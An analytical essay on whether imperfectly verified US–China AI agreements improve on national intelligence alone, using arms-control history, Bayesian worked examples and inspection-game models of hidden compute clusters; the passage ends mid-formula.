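# Imperfectly Verified AI Agreements Compared with Relying on National Intelligence Alone

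## The two standards for judging a treaty's monitoring

A state can learn about a rival's AI program through its intelligence services alone, or it can also sign an agreement under which each side reports what it has and lets the other check. The nuclear powers have decades of experience with such agreements, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have none that covers AI. Any they signed would have gaps, because software is easy to copy and neither government would give foreign inspectors unrestricted access to its laboratories. The question is whether an agreement with gaps is still worth having.

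People who disagree about whether a treaty's monitoring is good enough are often applying different standards. Under the catch-everything standard, an agreement is acceptable only if it would expose all or nearly all cheating. Under the baseline standard, an agreement is judged by whether a state would know more with it than without it. The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that American intelligence alone had a 30% chance of finding a secret Chinese data center within a year, and that an agreement raised the chance to 50% (both numbers are invented). The agreement would fail the catch-everything standard because half of such sites would still go undetected that year, but it would be a clear improvement under the baseline standard. Conversely, a treaty limiting only missile silos could come close to perfect verification, because silos are large, fixed and easy to spot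 by satellite, while adding very little to what a state with good satellites already knew.

The baseline standard uses two quantities. The *no-agreement baseline* is what a state would learn about its rival's program, and how soon, from its own intelligence and open sources if there were no agreement. The *information gain* is the difference between that baseline and what the state knows under an agreement. It can be negative, because a government that believes false reports, or that moves its analysts to other work because inspectors are in place, may know less than it would have without the agreement.

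### Terms, with an invented treaty as the example

Suppose two rivals agree to report every data center with a capacity above 50,000 *H100-equivalents* and to train large models only in those data centers. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

*National intelligence* is everything that a state's own services collect without the target's consent: satellite images, intercepts, cyber operations, human sources (such as a bribed clerk at a rival's chip importer) and analysis of open sources. Treaties use the narrower term *national technical means* for a state's own remote sensors when it uses them to check compliance. A satellite that photographs the cooling equipment on a rival's roofs is one example. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a guide for members of the US Congress, lists reconnaissance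 satellites, radar and electronic surveillance under this heading. It adds that the United States and Russia would run these systems even without a treaty to check, because they also supply basic intelligence.

*Monitoring* means collecting information about what the other side is doing, as when an analyst counts the cooling units in those photographs. *Verification* means judging from that information whether the other side is complying, as when ministers decide whether the count fits the number of chips the rival reported. The difference matters because monitoring always leaves some uncertainty, and somebody has to decide how to interpret it. The Congressional Research Service calls that step "essentially a political, rather than technical, process".

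An agreement adds two sources of information that a spy service cannot arrange by itself. A *declaration* is a state's formal statement of what it has and where, which others can check. In the invented treaty, it is a list of data centers with a chip count for each. An *on-site inspection* is a visit to a declared or suspected site by inspectors from the other side or an international body, who might open the racks and count the chips. Any information gain has to come from sources like these, either directly or by helping analysts decide where to point satellites.

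A rival's declaration can fail on correctness or completeness. *Correctness* means that what the rival declared is true, so a center listed at 60,000 chips really holds 60,000. *Completeness* means that the rival declared everything it should have, so no center is missing from the list. A *hidden cluster* is an unlisted group of AI chips large enough to matter under the agreement. Inspectors who visit listed sites are good at testing correctness but can do much less about completeness, because finding a hidden cluster requires searching the rest of the country, and much of that search relies on national intelligence.

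### How much cheating the American standard lets through

The United States has judged its treaties by *effective verification* rather than by whether monitoring would catch every violation. According to the Congressional Research Service, it has treated a treaty as effectively verifiable when it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. A treaty can pass this test even if violations too small to matter militarily go unnoticed for years, but it fails if a large violation is discovered too late, however certain the evidence.

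Timing therefore matters as much as detection. The *response window* is the time between detecting a violation and when a response would come too late. If a forbidden training run lasts 120 days and the other side can respond usefully until day 90, detection on day 30 leaves a window of 60 days, and detection on day 100 leaves none.

In the debate over New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, officials openly accepted that some cheating could go undetected. Defense Secretary Robert Gates wrote to the Senate that Russia would not be able to achieve "militarily significant cheating or breakout" under the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011), a brief in the treaty's favor, quotes the letter and concedes that the United States could never be 100% confident of Russian compliance. Gates based his assessment partly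 on the monitoring and partly on the ability of American forces to survive an attack and adapt, which meant that a moderate amount of cheating would not have changed much. How good the monitoring must be therefore depends on how much cheating a state can withstand, and it is not obvious what would protect a state in an AI race the way hard-to-destroy submarines do in a nuclear one.

The same brief quotes a calculation by Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists that quantifies the tolerance. In his example, Russia loads extra warheads on 10% of its missiles and lies about it in its declarations, so an inspection at a randomly chosen site has a 10% chance of exposing the lie. The chance that ten inspections, roughly a year's worth, all miss it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If Russia cheats on 20% of its missiles, the chance falls to about 11%. Oelrich chose 10% on the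 assumption that nobody would claim a difference of that size mattered militarily. The example illustrates effective verification because a violation that changes little has a fair chance of going undetected, but a bigger one would probably be caught. The calculation covers only the correctness of declarations, since it assumes that the altered missiles are at sites the inspectors may visit. It does not account for an undeclared missile hidden in a forest.

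Somebody still has to decide what counts as significant and how much doubt is too much. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, points out that no technical expert had produced either number. Each was a government's political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept, and the Soviet side also had to consider espionage, since inspectors looking for a bomb test would see other things too. The two sides also differed over inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never resolved their differences. The treaty they signed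 later that year did not ban underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive verification.

Science limited the argument, but neither side's preferred number of inspections followed from the seismology. A state could muffle a test by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity. How much this would help a cheater depended on the geology, the construction and what other traces the work would leave. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes opponents of the ban choosing the assumptions most generous to the cheater, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to muffle a test.

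The outcome looks poor by the baseline standard, because the United States got no inspections when it could have had three a year. But it may still have been right to refuse the offer, since accepting would have meant giving up its own underground tests in return for a Soviet promise that it could not check as well as it wanted.

Politicians within one country can also change how much doubt they will accept. In 2003 Senator Jon Kyl praised the Moscow Treaty, a three-page US–Russian agreement on warheads, partly because it had no monitoring provisions. A few years later, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complains, some of the same Republican senators who had backed that treaty were calling New START weak on verification. In fairness to the senators, the Moscow Treaty could rely on inspections under the 1991 START treaty, which were still running in 2003. START expired in December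 2009, so New START had to rely on its own provisions.

### "Better off with it", and the case against

Kyl himself had made the baseline argument in November 2009, when he warned that with START's end the United States would "lose a significant source of information" about Russian forces. The best-known version is from James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence. Urging early approval of New START, he asked whether, "from an intelligence perspective only", the country was better off with or without the treaty, and answered, "We're better off with it."

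The word "only" limits Clapper's remark, which does not claim that the treaty's limits were wise or that its inspections would catch a cheat. Even an ally of the treaty, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, quotes the remark with approval but also holds that a verification regime should be judged by whether it can verify the treaty's limits, not by its use for gathering intelligence. The Congressional Research Service makes a similar distinction. Details of a weapon that the treaty does not restrict may be valuable to an intelligence agency but useless for judging compliance. Anyone who argues from the baseline therefore has to show that the extra knowledge concerns something the state would act on.

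Critics' stronger objection to imperfect agreements is that weak monitoring can be worse than none because it gives cheaters *cover*. An agreement provides cover when it makes a violation easier to hide or excuse, or makes a response less likely. A clean inspection report can make the other side less watchful. A suspicious building can pass for a permitted one. A government that has staked its reputation on a treaty may not want to hear that the treaty is failing. If these effects are large, a state could learn more under an agreement and still end up less safe.

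### What is on the table for AI

The proposals for AI differ in how much they would restrict, and the mildest is advance declaration. In the version Daley works through, the United States and China would tell each other beforehand about any training run above a set quantity of computation, and an undeclared run of that size would be a violation. Both could keep building, but each would have warning of the other's large runs. A cap on computing power goes further and limits how many chips a state may gather or how large a run it may start. A verified pause would stop all training above some level, with each side checking that the other had stopped. The stricter the agreement, the more harm a missed violation does. A state that misses an undeclared run under a declaration agreement is caught by surprise but has kept pace in the meantime, whereas under a pause it has stopped its own training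 above the agreed level. Daley considers even a declaration agreement plausible only while neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting one, since a leader that did expect this would have little reason to give its rival notice.

Diplomacy in late 2026 has reached none of these. At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that these steps have no enforcement or verification mechanisms, and treats them as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other, rather than as arms control. The two countries are to use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according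 to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Bessent mentioned no means of checking this, and that same week Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. On November 24, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as set for November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December,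 at the G20 summit in Miami. For now, each country's knowledge of the other's AI program is close to the no-agreement baseline.

### Three comparisons

Whether an imperfect agreement would improve on relying on national intelligence alone depends on three comparisons between a world with the agreement and a world without it. One is how much sooner, or with how much more confidence, a state would find a hidden cluster or an undeclared training run, and whether it would find out in time to respond. Daley warns that a system that detects a forbidden run only after the rival has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

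A treaty can also change how the rival behaves. A government that expects inspectors may decide not to cheat, cheat on a smaller scale, or put more effort into hiding it. It may also sign to slow the other side down. A count of violations caught doesn't measure these effects, which could outweigh everything the inspectors find.

The last is what the state gives up in return. It accepts limits on its own program and lets the rival inspect it in turn. During the New START debate, some critics worried more about what Russian inspectors would see than about what American inspectors would miss. With AI the exposure could be worse, because the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military work. Daley lists what a monitor might learn while checking only the size of a training run: how fast the country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which facilities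 do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable process. A state that fears such leaks will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. That doubt gives opponents at home a reason to demand more intrusive inspections than the rival will accept.

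## Probability theory on what an extra source of information is worth

The information gain is easiest to calculate if the rival behaves the same way with or without an agreement. That is unrealistic, but it separates what an extra source is worth in itself from the ways a rival could spoil it. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In words, evidence should raise the probability of a hypothesis to the extent that the evidence is likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In symbols, with H for "the rival has a hidden cluster" and E for the evidence:

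P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability that there is a hidden cluster, as judged before the evidence arrives. P(H | E) is the *posterior*, the same probability judged afterwards. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hidden cluster exists.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a state thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a hidden cluster. The state's intelligence services have a 40% chance of detecting the cluster within a year if it exists, and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if it doesn't.

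In 1,000 situations like this, we would expect 100 to have a hidden cluster. The services detect 40 of these and miss 60, and they raise 45 false alarms in the other 900 situations. An alarm is therefore right in 40 cases out of 85, or 47%. The services raise no alarm in 915 cases, and 60 of those have a cluster, so the chance of a cluster when there is no alarm is 6.6%.

Suppose an agreement adds inspectors who detect a hidden cluster 30% of the time, never raise a false alarm, and are equally likely to succeed whether or not intelligence has found the site. They find 18 of the 60 clusters that the services missed, which raises detection from 40% to 58%. The chance that a cluster exists is now 4.7% if neither source raises an alarm (42 cases out of 897) and 56% if at least one does (58 out of 103). If inspectors detect a share *i* of clusters and intelligence a share *d*, inspections raise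 detection by *i* × (1 − *d*), here 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points, so they add most where intelligence is weakest.

The 56% is an average of two cases. A cluster certainly exists if inspectors find one, but the chance is 38% if intelligence raises an alarm and inspectors find nothing. After an alarm, a clean inspection should therefore lower a government's suspicion from 47% to 38%, which is still far too high to clear the rival.

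A good deal depends on the inspectors never being wrong. If they too raised false alarms 5% of the time, an alarm from at least one source would mean only a 40% chance of a cluster, less than an alarm from intelligence alone meant before. (Alarms from both would mean 84%.) The prior matters even more, as the same detection rates give very different answers to a trusting government and a suspicious one:

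| Prior chance of a hidden cluster | After silence, intelligence alone | After silence, with inspections | After an alarm, intelligence alone | After an alarm, with inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 7% | 10% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 4.7% | 47% | 56% |
| 30% | 21% | 16% | 77% | 83% |

These rates are for a whole year, and the response window may be much shorter. If detection is equally likely at any time of the year, the chance of finding the cluster within 90 days is about 12% with intelligence alone and 19% with inspections. The agreement still helps, but in both cases the state would probably find out too late.

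### What silence and a find each prove

Silence is weak evidence that no hidden cluster exists, because a source that misses most clusters is usually silent whether or not there is one. In the example, silence from intelligence multiplies the odds of a hidden cluster by 0.6/0.95, or 0.63, and silence from both sources multiplies them by 0.44. For silence from both sources to lower the probability of a hidden cluster from 10% to 1%, the two together would have to detect about 91% of hidden clusters.

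Waiting may not help much either, because if satellites cannot see a cluster in a tunnel this year, they will not see it next year, and later years without a detection add almost no evidence. If each year were instead an independent chance of detection, five years in which intelligence alone found nothing would reduce the 10% probability to about 1%.

A find can be much stronger evidence, and how strong depends on the rules as well as the sensors. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, point out that a complete ban on a weapon is easier to verify than a numerical limit, because under a ban a single sighting is clear evidence of a violation. Under a limit of 500 missiles, a photograph of one missile doesn't show a violation unless someone has counted the rest. They proposed giving each permitted weapon a tag that the other side can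 check. In *Tags* (1990), a later chapter on tanks and other conventional arms in Europe, they say this turns a numerical limit into a ban on untagged items. A sighting of an untagged item would then be evidence of a violation whether it came from an inspector, a satellite or a citizen of the inspected country.

A list of declared data centers does the same for buildings. Without an agreement, a satellite image of a large new data center in the rival's territory shows only that the data center exists. Under a cap on total chips, analysts would have to add up the chips at every other site before they could accuse the rival of a violation. If the rival has promised to list every site above a threshold, they need only check the list, because an unlisted site above the threshold is a violation whatever its chips are used for. The analysts still have to show that the building holds enough AI chips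 to exceed the threshold, and the rival can claim that the omission was a clerical error. The list also doesn't help detect forbidden work inside a declared site.

### How much damage to intelligence would cancel the gain

An agreement may make a state's own intelligence worse, for instance if the rival learns from inspectors' questions what the state can see, or if the state moves analysts to other work. In the example, the state would still detect more clusters than with no agreement unless intelligence's own detection rate fell from 40% to below about 14%, a loss of almost two thirds. If *d*′ is the reduced rate, detection under the agreement is 1 − (1 − *d*′) × 0.7, which equals the original 40% when *d*′ = 1/7.

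The general formula for the break-even rate is (*d* − *i*)/(1 − *i*). If inspectors detect only 10% of hidden clusters, the break-even rate is 33%, so fairly modest damage to intelligence would cancel the gain. If inspectors detect at least as many clusters as intelligence did alone, no amount of damage to intelligence could bring detection below its old level. The case for an agreement with weak inspections therefore depends heavily on the agreement not damaging intelligence.

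### Sources that miss the same sites

The 58% figure is based on the assumption that inspectors are as likely to find a cluster that intelligence has missed as one that it has found. That is probably too optimistic, since whatever hides a cluster from satellites and informers may also hide it from inspectors.

Suppose half of all possible hidden clusters are conspicuous and half are well concealed. Intelligence finds 80% of the conspicuous ones, inspectors find 60%, and neither ever finds a well-concealed one. Their overall rates are still 40% and 30%, but together they now find 92% of the conspicuous clusters, or 46% of all clusters. The gain from adding inspectors shrinks from 18 points to 6, and the break-even rate for intelligence rises from 14% to 25%. If inspectors found only clusters that intelligence would have found anyway, they would add nothing to detection.

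Inspectors could instead concentrate on the kinds of site that intelligence misses. If they found 60% of the well-concealed clusters and none of the others, the joint detection rate would be 70%.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with correlated errors is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If the sources are equally accurate and their errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, two sources are worth 1.33 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. A third satellite agency therefore adds very little to the first two if all three share the same blind spots.

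In practice, inspectors depend on intelligence for much of their search. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how international nuclear inspectors looking for secret facilities receive voluntary tips from national agencies and then investigate the suspect site. Under a draft AI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the body running the agreement would also rely mainly on member states for key intelligence. Treating a tip and the visit that follows it as two independent detections would therefore be double counting.

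A visit prompted by a tip doesn't raise the detection rate, but it is still useful because it can show whether the tip was right. If inspectors could visit every site that intelligence flagged, and always reached the correct answer, detection would stay at 40%, but they would rule out the 45 false alarms and turn the other 40 alarms into proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the similar point that satellite images and open sources are especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

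Intelligence also determines how many places inspectors have to search. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough electricity to mask a cluster of some 20,000 H100 chips. If a hidden cluster had to be at one of those fifty sites, and a visit always revealed it, 15 visits would give the example's 30% detection rate and 48 would give 96%. If nobody had narrowed the search and there were 5,000 candidate sites, 15 visits would give 0.3%.

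### Blackwell's theorem

James Clapper's remark that the United States was better off with New START "from an intelligence perspective only" has a counterpart in mathematics. The statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is better than another for every purpose. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) defines an experiment as anything whose outcome probabilities depend on the true state of the world, so a satellite pass over a suspected site would count. One experiment is *more informative* than a second if a decision-maker can do at least as well with the first, whatever the decision and however serious the possible mistakes. The first is *sufficient* for the second if someone who saw only the first's result could imitate the second by adding random noise.

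Blackwell proved that a sufficient experiment is always more informative, and that the two ideas are equivalent when the world has only two possible states, such as "hidden cluster" and "no hidden cluster". Others proved the equivalence for experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended it to experiments with infinitely many.

A decision-maker facing a fixed situation therefore cannot lose by receiving an additional signal. Anyone who has both the intelligence and the inspectors' report can ignore the report, so having both is at least as good for any decision as having the intelligence alone. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that a more informative source spreads the posteriors further apart. In the worked example, the posteriors are 6.6% and 47% with intelligence alone,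 and 4.7%, 38% and 100% when inspections are added. Their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is still the prior of 10%.

The value of the extra signal depends on the decision. Suppose the state would lose 100 units if it left a hidden cluster unanswered, while responding would lose it 20 units and prevent the larger loss. The state should respond whenever the chance of a cluster is above 20%. With no information, it would do nothing and have an expected loss of 10 units. With intelligence alone, it would respond to alarms and have an expected loss of 7.7. Adding inspections reduces the expected loss to 6.3, so they are worth about 1.4 units.

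If responding means a loss of 60 units, the state will act only if the probability of a violation is above 60%. An intelligence alarm puts that probability at only 47%, so intelligence alone is worth nothing. Inspectors' finds are certain, so they still reduce the expected loss from 10 units to 8.8. A signal that never changes a decision is worth zero, and no signal is worth less than zero in a fixed situation.

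The theorem does not rank every pair of options. Suppose the agreement brings inspections but cuts intelligence's detection rate to 10%, below the break-even point. Inspections and intelligence together then have a 37% chance of detecting a violation, compared with 40% with no agreement, but 30 of those 37 percentage points are certain finds. A government that would respond to any alarm might prefer to rely on intelligence alone, while one that would act only on proof would prefer the agreement.

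### Assumptions that fail between rivals

The theorem assumes a fixed situation, but a rival government may move, split up or abandon its cluster once it learns that inspectors are coming. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) explains that a lone decision-maker can ignore unwelcome information. In many games, however, extra information can leave a player worse off because, according to *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014), all the players react to the change in what one of them can observe.

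A state also can't assume that the signals are undistorted, because the rival produces some of them. Suppose an agreement requires declarations but no inspections, and the rival hands over a long, detailed and false list of its data centers. The other government is impressed and lowers its estimate of the chance of a hidden cluster from 10% to 3%. If intelligence then raises an alarm, the government puts the chance at just under 20% rather than 47%. At a response cost of 20 units, it doesn't respond. It would have been safer without the list, even though its intelligence is as good as before. The same thing can happen without a lie, if officials give a truthful but incomplete list more weight than it deserves. This is the negative information gain that critics of imperfect agreements worry about. Blackwell's theorem doesn't exclude it, because the theorem applies only when people know how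 reliable each signal is.

Ministers may also misuse good signals. Suppose that, for the sake of the treaty, they act only on what inspectors find and ignore alarms from intelligence. They would act on 30% of hidden clusters, compared with 40% if there were no treaty, but they would avoid all the false alarms. If each response counts as a loss of 20 units, these effects nearly cancel, with an expected loss of 7.6 under this rule and 7.7 without a treaty. The rule is a bad one if missing a cluster would be catastrophic and a false alarm only embarrassing.

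Finally, the theorem ignores what a country gives up to get the extra signal. Inspectors cost money, but the greater loss is usually what the rival learns from its own inspections in return. In the example, the agreement's information isn't worth having if the rival's inspections expose secrets worth more than 1.4 units. In a War on the Rocks essay, Daley writes that better analysis of monitoring data would expose more of those secrets as well as more violations.

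### When concealment improves faster than detection

The example's detection rates are also fixed in time. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, drop that assumption and model a race between the technologies for hiding a nuclear weapons program and those for finding one. They start with concealment at 20 points and detection at 50, on an arbitrary scale. Concealment then climbs an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because commercial AI and manufacturing tools improve steadily. Detection rises in occasional steps, because governments tend to upgrade it after a crisis. If G is concealment minus detection, the chance of catching a secret program is:

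P(detection) = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × G))

The 0.10 is a floor, included because even a very well-hidden program may be discovered somehow. Above it, the chance of detection rises steeply, from 12% when detection is 10 points behind concealment to 55% when the two are level and 98% when detection is 10 points ahead. The result therefore depends mostly on when concealment overtakes detection.

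Allison and Herzog assume that states start secret programs at a rate of one every twenty years. They compare ordinary upgrades to detection (5 points in year 3 and 4 in year 7) with a crash program (12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, along with better-integrated sensors). The chance of at least one undetected program in ten years comes out as follows:

| Doubling time of concealment technology | Ordinary upgrades | Crash program |
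|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% |

In the fastest case, the crash program only delays concealment's lead from about month 13 to month 17. Allison and Herzog then let states attempt up to four times as many secret programs once hiding becomes easy. This raises the figure for the fastest case to 76% with ordinary upgrades and 59% with the crash program.

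The model is meant as a heuristic rather than a forecast, and its inputs are judgments. The rate of attempts is based partly on a count of secret programs uncovered since 1991, which leaves out any program nobody found. The model also combines inspections with national intelligence, so it cannot show how much information an agreement adds.

A gain calculated at signing may not last. Allison and Herzog warn that treaties can lock in verification methods that technology then makes obsolete, which would lower the inspectors' 30% detection rate. But the detection rate of national intelligence may fall faster. If it fell from 40% to 10% while the inspectors' rate stayed at 30%, and the two remained independent, inspections would add 27 percentage points to the combined detection rate instead of 18.

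### Where real numbers would come from

All these calculations depend on detection rates, and the real rates are mostly secret or guessed. An agency that published its chance of finding a hidden data center would help rivals judge how much effort to put into hiding one. Outsiders can measure some of what is visible from public sources, but not what the agencies' intercepts and informers would add.

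Estimates of how much there is to find are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chips smuggled into China against American export controls, found evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations. It estimates that the true total through 2025 is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips worldwide have no known owner, and concludes that this leaves room for hidden facilities. Untraced chips are not necessarily in secret clusters, so these figures do not establish a prior, but they do make a very low one hard to defend.

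The record of past treaties is weaker evidence of how reliably monitoring detects cheating than it appears. Baker examined the strongest monitoring system for each of three kinds of treaty (those against the spread of nuclear weapons, US–Russian arms limits and test bans) and found no known major failure. Each system had faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating and had detected them all. But a system that caught only half of all violations would still catch three out of three about one time in eight. The known attempts also exclude any that were never discovered.

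The formula for the gain gives a wide range of answers because its inputs are so uncertain. If inspectors would find between 5% and 30% of hidden clusters, and intelligence alone between 20% and 80%, independent inspections would raise the share found by between 1 and 24 percentage points.

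## Game theory on how rivals respond to monitoring

The calculations so far have assumed a 10% chance that the rival has a hidden cluster, however closely anyone looks. A real government would take the monitoring into account before deciding whether to build one. Game theorists model that decision as an *inspection game*, in which an inspector checks on a party that has accepted a legal obligation but might gain by breaking it. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces these models to work on disarmament in the 1960s. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), the analyst looks for the best inspection scheme against a party that cheats strategically, and ideally for one that leads it to comply.

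### A two-by-two inspection game

Suppose a rival can comply with an agreement or violate it, and the other state can inspect or not. The payoffs below are invented. In each cell the inspecting state's payoff comes first and the rival's second.

| | Rival complies | Rival violates |
|---|---|---|
| State inspects | −1, 0 | −6, −30 |
| State does not inspect | 0, 0 | −25, 10 |

An inspection lowers the state's payoff by 1 unit and, we assume for now, always exposes a violation. A violation lowers that payoff by 5 units if the state finds it and by 25 if the state misses it. The rival gains 10 units from a violation the state misses and loses 30 from one the state finds.

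No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the state always inspected, the rival would comply, and the state would then save money by not inspecting. But if the state never inspected, the rival would violate. The only equilibrium is *mixed*, meaning that each side chooses at random, with probabilities that give the other no reason to switch.

If the state inspects with probability *p*, a violation is worth −30*p* + 10(1 − *p*) to the rival, and compliance is worth 0. The two are equal when *p* is 10/40, or 25%. If the rival violates with probability *q*, inspecting is worth −(1 − *q*) − 6*q* to the state, and not inspecting is worth −25*q*. These are equal when *q* is 1/20, or 5%. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the general formulas.

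Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs, so tripling the penalty to 90 leaves the rival's violation rate at 5%. The state inspects only 10% of the time, because it needs fewer inspections to keep the rival indifferent between violating and complying. Halving the cost of an inspection reduces violations to 2.5%.

### Announcing the inspection rate

The state does better if it can commit to an inspection rate in advance. Suppose it announces that it will inspect 25% of the time and the rival believes it. The rival then gains nothing by violating, and would lose by violating if the rate were slightly higher. In this version's equilibrium, the rival always complies, and the state's expected loss falls from 1.25 units to 0.25, the cost of the inspections. Game theorists call this *inspector leadership*, and von Stengel credits the idea to a 1966 paper by Michael Maschler.

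Commitment of this kind is easier under an agreement than with intelligence alone. A treaty can set an inspection rate, and both sides can see whether the inspectors turn up. An intelligence service can't show a rival how often it looks without revealing its methods, although secrecy has some deterrent value because the rival may overestimate what the service can see. Even under a treaty, the commitment may be hard to sustain once the rival complies, because inspectors then find nothing year after year and a finance ministry may question the expense.

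A fixed quota of inspections creates another problem, because the rival knows when the quota has been used up. Suppose the treaty allows one inspection in three months, and the rival wants to violate once and would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from succeeding. In von Stengel's solution, the state inspects in the first month with probability 25%, in the second with probability 25% and in the third with probability 50%. The rival complies as long as the inspection is unused. But half the time the state uses it before the third month, and the rival can then violate without risk. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall inspection frequency, using a public randomizing device.

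### How much detection deters

Real inspections miss things. If *d* is the gain from a successful violation, *b* the penalty for a failed one and *P* the probability of detection, a violation is worth (1 − *P*) × *d* − *P* × *b*. That is zero or less when

*P* ≥ *d* / (*b* + *d*)

If the penalty equals the gain from cheating, deterring it requires a 50% chance of detection. A penalty three times the gain requires 25%, and one nine times the gain requires only 10%. This is the main reason an agreement can work without catching every violation.

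Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, derive the detection rate needed to deter cheating when inspections can also produce false alarms. If an honest country faces a false alarm with probability α and loses *f* when one occurs, the required rate rises to (*d* + *f*α) / (*b* + *d*), where *d* is the gain from cheating and *b* is the penalty for being caught. With a gain of 10, a penalty of 30, a 20% chance of a false alarm and a loss of 15, it rises from 25% to 32.5%. False alarms make honesty less rewarding, so inspectors have to detect cheating more often to deter it.

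In the earlier example, intelligence alone detected 40% of hidden clusters, and adding inspections raised this to 58%. Under the formula, 40% detection deters a rival if the penalty is at least 1.5 times the gain, and 58% detection deters it if the penalty is at least 0.72 times the gain. Inspections therefore change the rival's decision only if the penalty is between 0.72 and 1.5 times the gain. If the penalty is larger, intelligence alone is enough to deter the rival, and if it is smaller, even intelligence and inspections together are not.

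All this assumes that detection leads to the penalty, but governments have sometimes found a violation and done little about it. If the state responds to only half of the violations it finds, 58% detection deters no better than 29% would, and the penalty has to be about 2.4 times the gain to deter cheating. But an agreement can make a penalty more likely. Without one, a secret data center breaks no promise, so it may be harder to rally allies or voters behind a response.

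### Information and restraint

A missed violation does more harm under a stricter agreement, and this extra harm can outweigh the benefit of better information.

Suppose again that there is a 10% chance of a hidden program, and that the state would lose 50 units by missing it if it were racing too. Without an agreement, the state's intelligence misses 60% of such programs, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.6 × 50 = 3.0. If the state signs a pause, it misses only 42% with the help of inspectors, but it loses 100 units from a missed program because it has paused its own. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 0.42 × 100 = 4.2, which is 1.2 units higher even though the state is better informed.

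A pause may still be worth it, because it lowers spending and reduces the danger from rushed development whenever the rival complies. In the example, those gains have to be worth more than 1.2 units. Deterrence could also make up the difference if the agreement reduced the chance of a hidden program from 10% to 7.1%, which would bring the expected loss back to 3.0. But a pause also raises the temptation to cheat, because a secret program gains more ground when the other side has stopped. If the rival's gain in the inspection game doubled from 10 to 20, the detection rate needed to deter it would rise from 25% to 40%.

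In the example of the hidden program, an agreement reduces the expected loss if a missed program does less than 1.43 times the damage it would have done without the agreement. An agreement to declare large training runs probably meets that condition, because neither side slows down. If a missed program still does 50 units of damage, the expected loss falls to 2.1 units. Getting a better view of the rival is therefore a strong reason for a declaration agreement, but a much weaker reason for a pause.

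### Coe and Vaynman on monitoring that reveals too much

States sign few arms control agreements, which is puzzling if partial detection can deter cheating and both sides would save money by not racing. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the other information that monitoring reveals.

In their model, one state may try to arm and the other watches. The arming state can stay *closed*, which leaves the watcher with intelligence alone, or *open* itself to cooperative monitoring such as inspections. Without a deal it arms, and the watcher tolerates this, arms in response or attacks. Under a deal it refrains, and the watcher gives it better terms in their other disputes. With discounting left out for simplicity, it will keep its side of a closed deal if

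(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

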